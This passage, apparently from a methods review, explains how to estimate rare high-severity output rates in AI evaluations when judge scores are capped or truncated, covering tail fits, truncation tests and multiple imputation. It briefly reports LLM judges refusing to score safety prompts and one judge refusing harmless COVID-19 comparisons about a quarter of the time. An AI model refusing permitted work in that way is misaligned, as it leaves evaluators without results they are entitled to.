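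*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a language-model study with coarse scores, found larger effects. In it, 21 open-weight models answered 10,000 factual questions, and judges scored the errors from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. The study borrows a rule from seismology in which the logarithm of the number of errors at or above severity m falls along a straight line with slope b, which is an exponential tail with σ = 0.434/b. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. By those slopes, 22% of DeepSeek's tail errors would be at least one point above the start of the tail, compared with 8% of Ministral's.

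Wang estimates b from the average recorded score, with a correction of half a step for the rounding:

b̂ = 0.434/(m̄ − m_min + δ/2),

where m̄ is the mean score at or above a chosen minimum m_min and δ is the step of 0.5. A 4 enters this average as exactly 4, whereas the capped likelihood would treat it as 4 or more and give a heavier tail. The rubric reserves scores near 4 for confident fabrication, so it isn't obvious that anything worse belongs above it.

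In a planned check, Wang merged the nine levels into seven and then five. The correlation between the models' new ranking by b and the original ranking was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Coarse scores can therefore make a fitted tail far less reliable than the calculation for the running example suggests. That calculation assumes a tail of known form and bands with known edges, and Wang had neither. On the full grid, an exponential curve fit best of five candidate families for only 4 of the 21 models.

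### How a Tobit model differs

Economists have long used the Tobit model to fit capped data. Its likelihood has the same two parts, a density for each uncapped value and a probability of reaching the cap for each capped one. But the standard version fits a single normal curve to the whole distribution, often with explanatory variables that shift its mean. Wang and Xiao describe their method as a Tobit model applied only to values above u, with a GPD in place of the normal curve.

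They object to whole-distribution models because a small error in the middle of the distribution can become a large one in the tail. Their example is the normal distribution and Student's t with 20 degrees of freedom, which look almost the same in the middle but differ substantially in their extreme quantiles. In the running example, a normal curve with 2% of outputs above 6 and 0.1% above 10 has 1.8 per 100,000 above 14, while a t curve with 20 degrees of freedom that matches both percentages has 4.3 per 100,000.

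An actual Tobit fit could be worse, because it might not pass through those points. The 98,000 outputs at 6 or below would dominate the likelihood, and a curve that described them well could miss the observed counts of 2,000 and 100. Tobit uses far more data, so it gives narrower intervals, which is a real advantage if severity is close to normally distributed throughout its range. Harm scores would not be close to normal if most outputs were piled up at the harmless end.

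### What happens when an analyst ignores the cap?

Wang and Xiao simulated data from four distributions with a tail index of 0.5 and capped the top 1% or 0.1% of values. They then applied two popular estimators that don't account for capping: the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of each tail value's ratio to the threshold, and a regression method by Gabaix and Ibragimov. In every case they used the top 5% of the sample as the tail.

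With 1% of the values capped, the Hill estimates were too low by 0.12 to 0.18 on average, which made the tail look much thinner than it was. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in at most 39% of the simulated datasets, and in none at a sample size of 5,000.

The results for 0.1% are milder. The Hill estimator's average error was between −0.04 and 0.03, and at a sample size of 1,000 its intervals contained the true value 88% to 98% of the time. At 5,000, that share fell to 73% for one distribution, and to 45% for the regression method, because the intervals narrowed with more data while the bias stayed about the same. The paper calls the bias severe even at 0.1%, which is fair for large samples but not for small ones.

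The share of the tail that is capped matters more than the share of all records that is capped. If the tail is the top 5% of values, capping 0.1% of all values affects one in fifty of those in the tail. In the running example, the cap also affects 0.1% of all outputs, but that is one in twenty of the outputs above 6.

### Fewer than about 250 tail observations

Even with the correct likelihood, confidence intervals are unreliable in small samples because they rely on the estimates being roughly normally distributed. Wang and Xiao therefore add a second method, which they recommend when fewer than about 250 uncapped values lie above u.

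The method starts from the k largest uncapped values and the number m of capped ones. Extreme value theory gives an approximate joint distribution for the largest values in a sample, which depends on ξ and on an unknown location and scale. To remove the location and scale, the method subtracts the smallest of the k values from each of the others and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. ξ is then the only unknown in the distribution of the results. The confidence interval consists of the values of ξ that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. The calculation does not use the cap itself, so it also works when the cap's exact value is unknown.

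In simulations with 1,000 observations, 50 of them in the tail, and 1% capped, intervals for ξ averaged about 1.4 in length with the ordinary likelihood and 0.73 with the small-sample method. Both sets of intervals contained the true value at least 93% of the time. The small-sample method was more reliable for the 99.9th percentile, the value that one observation in 1,000 exceeds. With 0.1% capped, its intervals contained the true percentile in 94% or 95% of datasets, compared with 82% or 83% for the ordinary intervals. By 5,000 observations, the two methods gave similar results.

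The small-sample method as published considers only tail indices between 0 and 1. That range suits incomes, but a tester can't assume it for severity scores, which may well have an exponential tail or one with an upper limit. Wang and Xiao say their method extends easily to other ranges, and a tester would need that extension before applying the method to severity scores.

### American earnings and economic disasters

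Wang and Xiao's first real dataset is the 2019 US Current Population Survey, which caps reported earnings at $310,000. Of 115,424 people aged 18 to 70, 672 (0.58%) had capped earnings. With the top 5% as the tail, the 95% interval for ξ was 0.41 to 0.52. The interval for the 99.9th percentile was $626,000 to $756,000, more than twice the cap. Estimating this percentile uses the same fitted curve as estimating a rate, but the rate is fixed at one in 1,000 and the threshold is the unknown.

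The results for subgroups are harder to believe. The interval for ξ was 0.88 to 1.00 for white men but 0.35 to 0.53 for all men. White men make up 78% of the men in the sample, and the extreme tail of a mixed population is as heavy as the heaviest tail among its subgroups. If white men's earnings have a tail index near 0.9, the index for all men can't be near 0.45. Sampling error alone can't explain the conflict, because the intervals already allow for it. In both groups nearly a fifth of the tail was capped, so the fits relied on a fairly narrow band of earnings below $310,000, and small irregularities in that band probably had a large effect.

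The second dataset lists 157 disasters, which are falls in national output of more than 10%, in 36 countries between 1870 and 2005. Records are missing for Greece, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore during the Second World War, and Wang and Xiao treated these four cases as capped values larger than all the others. Their small-sample method gave an interval for ξ of 0.57 to 1.00, where 1 is the highest value it considers. The Hill estimator, which ignored the four cases, gave 0.12 to 0.17. In the economic model that uses these figures, the heavier tail lowers estimated risk aversion from about 3 to about 0.75.

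Four missing disasters are unlikely to explain all of that gap. They make up 2.5% of the tail, and in the paper's simulations, capping 2% of the tail lowered the Hill estimate by at most 0.04. Much of the rest probably arises because the Hill estimator uses ratios to the threshold, so adding a constant to every value changes its result but not the small-sample method's.

### Pareto adjustments for capped wages

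Labour economists usually need a replacement value for each capped wage. *Measuring wage inequality under right censoring* (Nicolau, Raposo and Rodrigues, 2020) compares the common approaches. Some researchers drop the capped wages, while others multiply the cap by a fixed factor. Lemieux used 1.4 for hourly wages, and Autor, Katz and Kearney used 1.5 for weekly wages.

Multiplying capped scores by a fixed factor may be adequate for estimating an average, but it is useless for estimating a rate. In the running example, a factor of 1.4 turns all 100 capped 10s into 14s, so none is above the harm line, while a factor of 1.5 turns them all into 15s, which puts all 100 above it.

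Fitting a Pareto tail, in which the share of values above y falls in proportion to y^(−1/ξ), gives a better factor. This is the special case of the GPD with σ = ξu. The average value above the cap is then T/(1 − ξ), so a factor of 1.5 assumes a ξ of one third. Nicolau and colleagues estimated that the right factor for American weekly wages had risen to about 1.85 by 2017, which corresponds to a ξ of 0.46. The average becomes infinite when ξ reaches 1, so they switch to the median well before that point. No such switch is necessary for a rate, because the share of capped values above c is (T/c)^(1/ξ), which is always between 0 and 1.

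The plain Hill estimator gives the wrong ξ for this purpose, but Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore published an easy correction in 2016. The corrected estimator takes the logarithm of the ratio of each tail wage to the threshold, with capped wages entered at the cap, then adds these logarithms and divides by the number of uncapped tail wages instead of all tail wages. This is the same formula as for the exponential scale, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable divided by its threshold is exponential.

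Nicolau and colleagues extend the correction so that the tail can vary with age, education, industry and other characteristics. In one simulation, the tail was the top 20% of wages, the cap affected a quarter of those wages, and the true ξ ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 across individuals. Ignoring the cap lowered the estimate for the heaviest tail from 0.37 to about 0.23 but barely changed the estimate for the thinnest. The bias was as large with 50,000 observations as with 2,500. Allowing for the cap removed nearly all of the bias when the tail was exactly Pareto. When the tail was only approximately Pareto, some bias remained, but most of it was also present without a cap.

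Ignoring a cap hides differences between groups, because the cap removes the most from the group with the heaviest tail. In the 2017 wage data, working in finance lowered the estimated Pareto exponent 1/ξ by 9% without the correction and by 20% with it. Similarly, a tester who compared categories of prompts without allowing for the cap could miss a dangerous category.

The corrected Hill formula is also used for random censoring, where every observation has its own limit. *Kernel estimation for the tail index of a right-censored Pareto-type distribution* (2021) does the same calculation, dividing the plain Hill estimate by the uncensored share of the tail. But the theory for random censoring doesn't apply to a fixed cap, which censors every value above it. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) assumes that the limits themselves have a heavy tail, so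 some are extremely high and leave a few extreme values uncensored.

A strict Pareto tail has one fewer parameter than the GPD, so it needs less data, but it assumes that ratios of scores are meaningful. In the running example, the Pareto tail that puts 5% of exceedances at the cap gives an estimate of 14 outputs per 100,000 above a score of 14. If the scale had started at 0 instead of 1, every score, the cap and both thresholds would be one lower, and the estimate would be 15. Larger shifts change the Pareto estimate more, but the GPD estimate stays the same under any shift. Wages and counts of leaked records have a natural zero, but a harm rubric usually doesn't, so the GPD is the safer choice for judge scores.

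## What changes when records above the limit are missing rather than capped?

The fits in the running example relied on knowing that 100 outputs had reached the cap. If the pipeline had deleted those outputs, leaving 99,900 scores below 10, the tester would lose even the worst-case limit of 122 per 100,000, because that limit is calculated from the share of records at the cap. Without an assumption about the tail, the tester could not use the remaining scores to put an upper limit on how many outputs the pipeline removed.

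### How records go missing

A score can be missing because the judge refused to give one. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) compares six Portuguese-language models, with Claude as the judge. Claude refused to score any model's answers to two of the six safety prompts. The provider's interface returns refusals as normal responses rather than errors, so the safety averages covered only four prompts. All eight of the project's earlier result files had the same gap, and none of the reports mentioned it.

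Judges may also refuse harmless material. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. A Claude Sonnet judge refused 24.7% of the time and gave an unreadable answer another 22.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the time, and the other 23 judges never refused.

Parsing failures can also remove scores. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges rated 1,200 responses from a dental-hygiene coach on seven metrics. One judge had only 7 of its 8,400 scores missing. Across the five judges, missing scores clustered in particular judges and metrics rather than occurring at random, and for one judge they also clustered in longer prompts.

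In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, one judge labelled 1,335 of 2,298 responses (58.1%) as non-responsive, although some of these were long technical answers. Two other judges gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. Discarding every response labelled non-responsive would have removed real answers. In the same benchmark, most refusals by Anthropic's models came back as content-filter notices and never reached a judge.

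Discarding runs that time out could have a similar effect, since a long chain of harmful actions takes more time than a refusal.

None of these cases shows that the missing records were the most severe ones. In the Portuguese comparison, refusals depended on the prompt, so both mild and severe answers were missing.

Some pipelines drop records from the harmless end. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a bias evaluation that removed refusals before scoring by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and requiring at least 50 characters. Such a filter makes severe outputs look more common. If half of the 100,000 outputs in the running example were refusals and the pipeline dropped them, the capped share would double from 0.1% to 0.2%.

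The method below therefore applies only when severity itself determines which records are missing.

### The truncated likelihood

An output above the tail threshold u now enters the file only if its severity is below T. The likelihood allows for this by dividing each density by the probability of staying below T. If h(y) is the GPD density and H(y) is the probability of an excess greater than y, each score contributes

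h(yᵢ) / [1 − H(T − u)],

and the log-likelihood for r recorded scores is

ℓ(ξ, σ) = −r log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ) − r log[1 − H(T − u)].

Only the last term differs from the version for capped scores, which had m log H(T − u) in its place. The number of outputs above the limit, m, no longer appears, so the tester has to estimate it from the fitted curve:

m̂ = r × H(T − u) / [1 − H(T − u)].

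For an exponential tail, the best σ is the one that matches the average recorded excess:

ȳ = σ − (T − u)/(e^((T − u)/σ) − 1).

The 1,900 excesses in the running example average 1.125 points, which gives a σ of 1.335, the same as before. The fitted curve puts 5% of the tail above 10, so the estimated number of missing outputs is 1,900 × 0.05/0.95 = 100. The estimated rate above 14 is again 5 per 100,000. The estimates match because the invented scores follow an exponential curve.

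The uncertainty is larger, however, even if the tester knows that the tail is exponential. The 95% interval for the number of missing outputs is then about 75 to 133, and the interval for the rate above 14 is 3.4 to 7.4 per 100,000, compared with 3.8 to 6.6 when the 100 outputs are in the file.

The cost is much higher if the tester also has to estimate ξ. Its standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.082, because very different tails can produce almost the same scores below 10:

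| Severity | ξ = −0.13 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 1,040 | 1,054 | 1,068 |
| 7 to 8 | 520 | 499 | 476 |
| 8 to 9 | 240 | 236 | 233 |
| 9 to 10 | 100 | 111 | 123 |
| Above 10 (missing) | 51 | 100 | 185 |
| Above 14 (also missing) | 0.04 | 5 | 35 |

The outer columns are close to the ends of the 95% confidence interval for ξ, so the data can't rule out either tail. The rate above 14 could be from almost zero to nearly 40 per 100,000. With the capped records included, the interval was 2 to 12. A developer who can tolerate 20 per 100,000 could accept the model on the capped data but couldn't decide on the truncated data.

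### Estimators for truncated tails

Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska published an estimator for truncated Pareto tails in 2006. Let G be the average of log(Sᵢ/u) over the recorded tail, which is the ordinary Hill estimate of ξ, and let R be u divided by the largest recorded score. The estimator finds the α that solves

G = 1/α + R^α log R/(1 − R^α),

and then ξ = 1/α. Because log R is negative, the result is always larger than the Hill estimate, which is too low when the top of the tail is missing. As the limit rises, R approaches zero and the correction vanishes. The largest recorded score stands in for T, so the method works even if nobody knows the limit.

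In the running example, G is 0.164 and R is about 0.6, which gives an α of 4.6 and a ξ of 0.22. The fitted Pareto curve implies 200 missing outputs and a rate of 43 per 100,000 for scores above 14, whereas the exponential curve implied 100 missing outputs and a rate of 5 per 100,000. When the file contains the 100 outputs as capped scores, the corrected Hill formula gives a Pareto estimate of 24 per 100,000. The earlier Pareto estimate of 14 per 100,000 used only the share of capped scores. The choice of curve therefore matters more when the number of outputs above the limit is unknown.

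*Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues, 2014) builds on this estimator and estimates D, the odds that a value lies above the limit. Multiplying D by the number of records in the file gives the number missing. In the running example, D is 100/99,900, or about 0.001.

They also use D in a graphical check, the truncated Pareto QQ-plot. An ordinary Pareto QQ-plot graphs the logarithm of each score against log(j/n), where j is the score's rank from the top. A Pareto tail gives a straight line, but truncation bends it because the ranks omit the missing outputs. In the running example, the highest recorded score has rank 1 but would rank 101st if the missing outputs were included. The truncated version corrects the ranks by using log(D̂ + j/n) instead. A straight line then supports the truncated Pareto model, but because D̂ is estimated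 from that model, the plot can make a wrong model look better than it is.

*Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2018) extends the approach to the GPD for any ξ above −0.5 and gives a test for truncation. The test statistic is the number of tail values, k, multiplied by the fitted probability of exceeding the largest recorded value. If nothing is missing, the statistic averages about 1 and follows a standard exponential distribution, so a result of t has a p-value of e^(−t), and any result above 3 is significant at the 5% level. The running example gives 1,900 × 0.05 = 95, which is overwhelming evidence of a limit.

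The test has little power when only a few records are missing. Beirlant and colleagues say that distinguishing such light truncation from no truncation is practically impossible. In their simulations with 500 records and a limit at the 99th percentile, the average p-value for exponential and lognormal data was above or just below 5%, although most individual samples gave a significant result. This weakness matters for harm evaluations because three deleted outputs out of 100,000 could all have had severities above 14.

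The truncated fit can also be less accurate when no records are missing. In simulations with complete samples from a Pareto distribution, the new estimator of ξ had the largest mean squared error of the four methods.

### Which distribution does the tester want?

The truncated fit gives two sets of quantiles. The value that a fraction p of the recorded outputs exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ) × {[(D + k/n)/(D + p)]^ξ − 1},

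where n is the number of records in the file. For the underlying distribution, p(1 + D) replaces D + p in the denominator. With the exponential fit to the running example, one recorded output in 10,000 exceeds 9.9, while one in 10,000 of all the outputs exceeds 13.1.

If the filter that removed the severe outputs will also run in deployment, users will see the recorded distribution, so the first figure applies. If the filter exists only in the evaluation pipeline, the second figure applies, and reporting the first could badly understate the risk.

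### A real upper end can look the same

The data may contain no scores above 10 because the model can't produce anything worse than a 10. In that case, the scores can stop as abruptly as they do when a filter deletes the worst ones. A fixed limit gives the recorded data a tail index of −1, the same as a uniform distribution, even if the underlying tail is heavy.

Two datasets in the 2018 paper show the difference. One lists the 200 largest earthquakes caused by gas extraction around Groningen in the Netherlands. Geophysicists use a model in which magnitudes have a maximum, and the fitted maximum is about 3.75. The estimate of D is between 0.01 and 0.02, but this doesn't mean that one or two earthquakes are missing for every 100 recorded.

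The other dataset contains the sizes of diamonds from a mine whose recovery process can miss large stones and discard them with the waste. Here D is about 0.02, and it does estimate the number of missing stones. A mining company can use it to decide whether to search the waste again.

The same statistical model fits both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose, which the test for truncation can't show. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, found that a truncated curve fitted wildfire sizes in Alberta much better than an unlimited one, while Portuguese wildfires gave no reason to reject an unlimited tail. The Alberta result suggests that the sizes have a limit, but it doesn't explain why.

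### Counting the dropped records

An AI tester can usually count the missing records by comparing the number of outputs generated with the number scored. If the model generated 100,000 outputs and the file has 99,900 scores, 100 are missing. If the log also shows that the pipeline dropped those 100 because their severity was 10 or more, the tester can enter them as capped scores. The likelihood for capped data then applies, and the interval for the rate above 14 shrinks back to 2 to 12 per 100,000.

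Several evaluations already keep such records. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), a study of jailbreak graders, stores unreadable grades under their own label. Bellibatlu and colleagues log refusals separately from unreadable answers. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and list the judge's refusals for each model. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), one tested model refused 10 of 610 conversations and another refused 3. The study reports both models' scores with and without those conversations, and the differences were within the margin of error.

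The number of dropped records is enough to fit a tail only if those records are the ones above the limit. Suppose the log shows 100 dropped outputs, but 60 of them were harmless responses with formatting errors. Entering all 100 as capped in an exponential fit gives an estimated rate of 5 per 100,000 above a score of 14, whereas entering only the 40 severe ones gives 2.6 per 100,000.

A gradual limit causes a different error. Suppose a filter removes every output that scores above 10 and a random 30% of those between 8 and 10. The tail then looks thinner than it is. An exponential fit that assumes a sharp limit at 10 would estimate 59 missing outputs above 10 instead of 100, and a rate above 14 of 1.9 per 100,000 instead of 5 per 100,000. A judge that refuses more often as outputs get worse would probably have this effect.

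Written exclusion rules help the tester tell which situation applies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) excludes responses that are too garbled to score, but under its rules unsafe content alone is not a reason to exclude a response. If the log records how many outputs were dropped but not why, the tester can still use the worst-case limit of 122 per 100,000, provided that every output scoring above 14 is among the 100 dropped ones.

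## What does multiple imputation add to a fitted tail?

A fitted tail gives the tester the rate of severities above 14 but no individual severities for the 100 capped outputs. Many other calculations, such as an average severity or a regression of severity on prompt type, need a number for every output. Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, supplies those numbers. The tester replaces each capped score with a random draw from the fitted tail, analyses the completed file, and repeats this many times. The differences between the results show how much the unknown scores affect the analysis.

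### The procedure

In the running example, the steps are:

1. Fit a generalized Pareto tail to the 2,000 outputs above 6, using the likelihood for capped scores. The fit gives a tail index ξ of 0 and a scale σ of 1.335. The standard errors are 0.032 for ξ and 0.036 for log σ, and the correlation between the two is −0.77.
2. Draw new parameters, ξ* and σ*, from a normal distribution with those means, standard errors and correlation (for σ, on the log scale).
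3. For each capped record, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and set the severity to 10 + (τ/ξ*)(U^(−ξ*) − 1), where τ = σ* + 4ξ*. If ξ* is 0, this becomes 10 − σ* log U.
4. Analyse the completed file as if all 100,000 scores were real, and keep the estimate and its variance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are M completed files, and combine the results.

With the exponential tail from step 1, a U of 0.30 gives a severity of 11.6 and a U of 0.05 gives 14.0. Each capped record therefore exceeds 14 with probability 0.05, and a completed file has about 5 events.

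Step 2, redrawing the parameters for each file, is easy to leave out. It raises the standard deviation of the number of events across files from 2.2 to about 2.8, because the fit doesn't determine the tail exactly. A draw with ξ* = 0.05 typically gives about 8 events, and one with ξ* = −0.05 gives 2 or 3. *Mission Imputable* (2023) uses normal draws of this kind to fill in a censored explanatory variable 15 times. *Maximum likelihood multiple imputation* (von Hippel, 2012) describes a simpler alternative, resampling the records with replacement and refitting the model before each imputation.

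Blanking out the capped scores and running standard imputation software would be a mistake. The default method in mice, a popular R package, copies a value from a similar record with a known value. No known score is above 10, so no completed file would contain an event. Reiter (2003) demonstrates the problem with a simulation in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*. He replaced every value above 10 in samples of 100 with values drawn from the whole sample, and only 20.7% of the nominal 95% intervals for the mean contained the true value. When he drew the replacements only from the values above 10, 94.5% did.

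Multiple imputation software usually assumes that, given the observed data, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. A cap violates this assumption. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, notes that the method still works if the analyst models the reason values are missing. With a cap, that reason is known exactly.

### Rubin's rule and Reiter's rule

The combined estimate is the average of the M estimates. Its variance has two ingredients. W is the average of the variances calculated within the completed files, and B is the variance of the M estimates around their average. Rubin's rule gives the total as

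V = W + (1 + 1/M)B,

and Reiter's gives it as

V = W + B/M.

Rubin's rule is for values that nobody recorded, while Reiter's is for a statistical agency that has every value but replaces some with random draws before publishing, to protect people's privacy. The agency fits its model to the real values, so estimates from the published files are centred on the one that the real data would give. W already measures how much that estimate would vary from sample to sample. The only extra error comes from publishing a limited number of files, and it disappears as M grows.

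A tester with capped scores can't centre the imputed files on the real answer, because the draws come from a curve fitted to the scores below the cap. The gap between the curve's estimate and the real answer is a further source of error. The extra B term in Rubin's variance formula measures it correctly only if the parameters are redrawn for each file. Reiter and Kinney (2012), in *Inferentially Valid, Partially Synthetic Data*, showed that an agency replacing values it holds can skip the redrawing, but that it is still necessary for values that were never observed.

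We can test the rules on the running example. Suppose the tester refits the tail in each completed file and calculates the rate above 14 from the new fit. The tester works with the logarithm of the rate because its errors are closer to normal. With many files, W is 0.090 and B is 0.104.

| Method | Standard error of the log rate | 95% interval, per 100,000 | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped likelihood, no imputation | 0.44 | 2.1 to 11.8 | 95% |
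| Redrawn parameters, Rubin's rule | 0.44 | 2.1 to 11.8 | 95% |
| Fixed parameters, Rubin's rule | 0.37 | 2.4 to 10.3 | 90% |
| Reiter's rule, with or without redrawing | 0.30 | 2.8 to 9.0 | 82% |

These figures use large-sample formulas and assume that the tail is generalized Pareto. Rubin's rule with redrawn parameters gives the same interval as the likelihood, while Reiter's rule leaves out the uncertainty that the cap creates. Rubin's rule is the right choice for scores whose true values nobody observed.

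B makes up just over half of the total variance, so by von Hippel's formula about 10 files bring the combined estimate within 5% of the best possible efficiency. A 95% interval requires more files. Murray gives Rubin's approximate degrees of freedom as (M − 1)(1 + 1/r)², where r is (1 + 1/M)B/W. With five files, there are about 12 degrees of freedom here, so the interval's multiplier is 2.2 instead of 1.96. With a hundred files, there are more than 300, and the correction is negligible.

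### Counting events in the completed files

Rubin's rule gives the wrong interval if the analyst counts the outputs above 14 in each completed file instead of refitting the tail. The average count is still about 5.

For a count of rare events, the variance within a file, W, is about equal to the count, which is 5 here. The variance between files, B, is about 8 when the parameters are redrawn. The total variance is 13, and the 95% interval runs from −2 to 12 per 100,000. If the tester repeated the whole evaluation many times, the variance of the estimate would be only about 4.9.

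W is too large because its formula is for counting real scores without a model, while the imputed scores come from a curve that also draws on the 1,900 scores below the cap. Yang and Kim (2015), in *A note on multiple imputation for method of moments estimation*, work out the bias for the standard case, where values are missing at random. In a simulation with 200 records, Rubin's variance was almost exactly right for a mean but up to 24% too large for a proportion. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between the imputation and the analysis uncongeniality.

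Reiter's rule gives a variance of 5 for the count, which matches the real variance only by coincidence. If the tester knew that the tail was exponential, the real variance would fall to about 0.6, but Reiter's rule would still give 5.

Refitting the tail avoids the problem. Another solution is to resample the original records, impute, count, repeat the whole sequence, and take the interval directly from the spread of the results. Bartlett and Hughes (2019) found in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification* that resampling before imputing gives valid variances, while the reverse order generally doesn't.

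For a single rate, multiple imputation gives about the same answer as the fitted tail if the curve fits well. As M grows, the average count approaches 100 times the fitted probability that a capped output exceeds 14. In the exponential case, that count is 5. The two answers can differ if the curve fits badly, so a large gap between them is a reason to distrust the curve. For example, the Pareto curve from the corrected Hill formula predicts 138 outputs above 10, although only 100 reached the cap. The rate calculated directly from this curve is 24 per 100,000, but drawing from it and counting gives 17, because imputation keeps the number of capped records at 100.

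### American household incomes

*Measuring Inequality Using Censored Data* (Jenkins, Burkhauser and colleagues, 2009) is the most thorough application of multiple imputation to capped data. It examines whether household income inequality in the United States rose between 1995 and 2004, using the Current Population Survey, which records 24 types of income and caps each one separately. In the public files, between 2.1% and 5.7% of people lived in a household with at least one capped income, depending on the year. The share was about 0.5% in the Census Bureau's internal files, which have higher caps.

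*Estimating Trends in US Income Inequality Using the Current Population Survey* (Burkhauser, Feng and colleagues, 2008) traces the internal caps to computers in the 1970s, which could store only five digits for an income. The bureau kept a cap after that limit was gone, partly because it doubted the accuracy of extremely high answers and partly for confidentiality.

Since 1995 the bureau has replaced each capped income in the public files with a cell mean, the average of the internal values above the cap for similar people. This is single imputation, because each unknown income gets one value. But it removes the real differences between people in a cell by giving them all the same income, and the averages come from internal files that are also capped.

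The first fault ruins an estimate of a rare-event rate because all 100 capped outputs end up on the same side of the harm line. Multiplying every capped score by a fixed factor is useless for the same reason.

Jenkins and colleagues replaced the cell means with multiple imputation. They fitted a curve to each year's incomes with a likelihood that allows for the caps, then drew a value above the cap for each capped household income. They calculated several measures of inequality and their variances from the completed file. They repeated the drawing and the calculation 100 times for each year and combined the results with Reiter's rule.

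Their curve was the generalized beta distribution of the second kind (GB2), which has the density

f(y) = a y^(ap − 1) / {b^(ap) Beta(p, q) [1 + (y/b)^a]^(p + q)}.

Here b sets the scale, and a, p and q set the shape (this p is not the rare-event rate). The GB2 includes several standard income curves as special cases and the lognormal as a limit. Far above b, the share of incomes above y falls in proportion to y^(−aq), so the tail index is 1/(aq). Its four parameters let the GB2 describe both the middle and the top of the distribution, whereas the generalized Pareto describes only the top. The researchers fitted the GB2 to the richest 70% of people, and it closely matched the observed incomes in every year.

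To draw an income above a cap t, they took a random number u between 0 and 1 and found the income y at which the fitted cumulative share F(y) equals F(t) + u[1 − F(t)].

In the imputed internal data, few changes were significant. The shares of total income going to poorer and richer groups did not differ significantly in any of the 36 pairs of years compared. The Gini coefficient did rise significantly, from 0.431 in 1995 to 0.445 in 2004. Half the squared coefficient of variation, an index that gives more weight to the highest incomes, rose from 0.97 to 1.16, but its standard errors were 0.19 and 0.29, so that change could easily be chance.

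The cell means followed the trend in inequality fairly well, but they understated its level in every year and their confidence intervals were much too narrow. The 2004 Gini coefficient differed significantly from only the 1995 figure on the imputed internal data, but from the 1995, 1996, 1998, 1999 and 2000 figures with cell means. The index weighted towards the top showed no significant changes with imputation but several with cell means.

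The researchers also imputed the capped incomes in the public files without using the internal files. This is the closest the study comes to a test of extrapolation, because the internal files record many of the incomes above the public caps. The imputed public data generally understated inequality, and usually gave results closer to the cell-mean figures than to the imputed internal ones. The researchers attributed this to the larger share of capped incomes in the public files, which made the curve harder to fit.

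The researchers never saw the incomes above the internal caps, yet they treated the GB2 parameters as known and used Reiter's rule for their intervals. They reasoned that the Census Bureau sets the caps, so chance plays no part in which incomes are hidden. But the cap in the running example is fixed too, and Reiter's rule still gives intervals that are too narrow. Their paper also describes Rubin's rule as the one for fully synthetic data, whereas Reiter gives it as the rule for missing data and cites a third formula for fully synthetic files. Wider intervals would strengthen their main finding that few changes were significant, but some of the significant changes might no longer be significant.

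A comparison with tax records is less encouraging. Burkhauser and colleagues used the same kind of imputation for 1975 to 2004 and compared the results with figures Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez derived from tax data. The trends agreed closely for people between the 90th and 99th percentiles. For the richest 1%, the tax data showed a much larger share of income and a much larger rise in that share. The two sources define income differently, which may explain part of the gap, but the disagreement is greatest where the survey depends most on imputed values.

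### Averages, comparisons and regressions

The 100 completed files are more useful when the tester has several questions, because the tester can use the same files to estimate the average severity, its spread and the rates above 12 and 14. Each analysis needs only ordinary software and a rule for combining the results from the files.

The average severity of the 2,000 outputs above 6 is 7.27 if the capped scores stay at 10, and 7.33 if the tester imputes them from the exponential tail. The difference is small because only one in twenty of these outputs is capped. The average needs more care with a heavy tail, because the variance in step 4 has no finite theoretical value if ξ is 0.5 or more, so a few extreme draws can dominate W.

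Comparing two language models shows why B matters. Suppose a second model, tested in the same way, has a fitted rate of 14 per 100,000 above the harm line, against 5 for the first, with a similar standard error. If the tester treats the imputed scores as real, any ratio above about 2.3 is significant at the 5% level, so the observed ratio of 2.8 looks like clear evidence that the second model is worse. With B included, the ratio has to exceed about 3.4, so calling 2.8 significant would be a mistake, the same one that the cell means caused in the income data.

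If the imputed scores will be used in a regression, the imputation model has to include every relationship that the regression will be used to test. Suppose the tester wants to know whether severity rises faster with conversation length for cyber prompts than for others, but draws all the capped scores from one common tail. The imputed scores then contain no such difference, and the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson (2026), in *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching*, note that Rubin's intervals can be too narrow when the imputation model omits an interaction of this kind. Murray generally advises making the imputation model at least as detailed as the analysis, because any error from excess detail usually makes the intervals too wide.

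### Imputation in language-model research

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published work that applies multiple imputation to capped AI evaluation scores. The closest studies use language models to fill in missing values or use the theory of multiple imputation for another purpose.

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) fills in missing survey answers and then estimates how each opinion relates to political ideology. Of the methods it compares, only a conventional statistical one redraws the parameters of its imputation model, so the combined variance for the language models can be too small. Sampling a judge 20 times for the likely severity of a capped output would have the same weakness, because all 20 answers would share the judge's systematic errors. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods based on decision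 trees.

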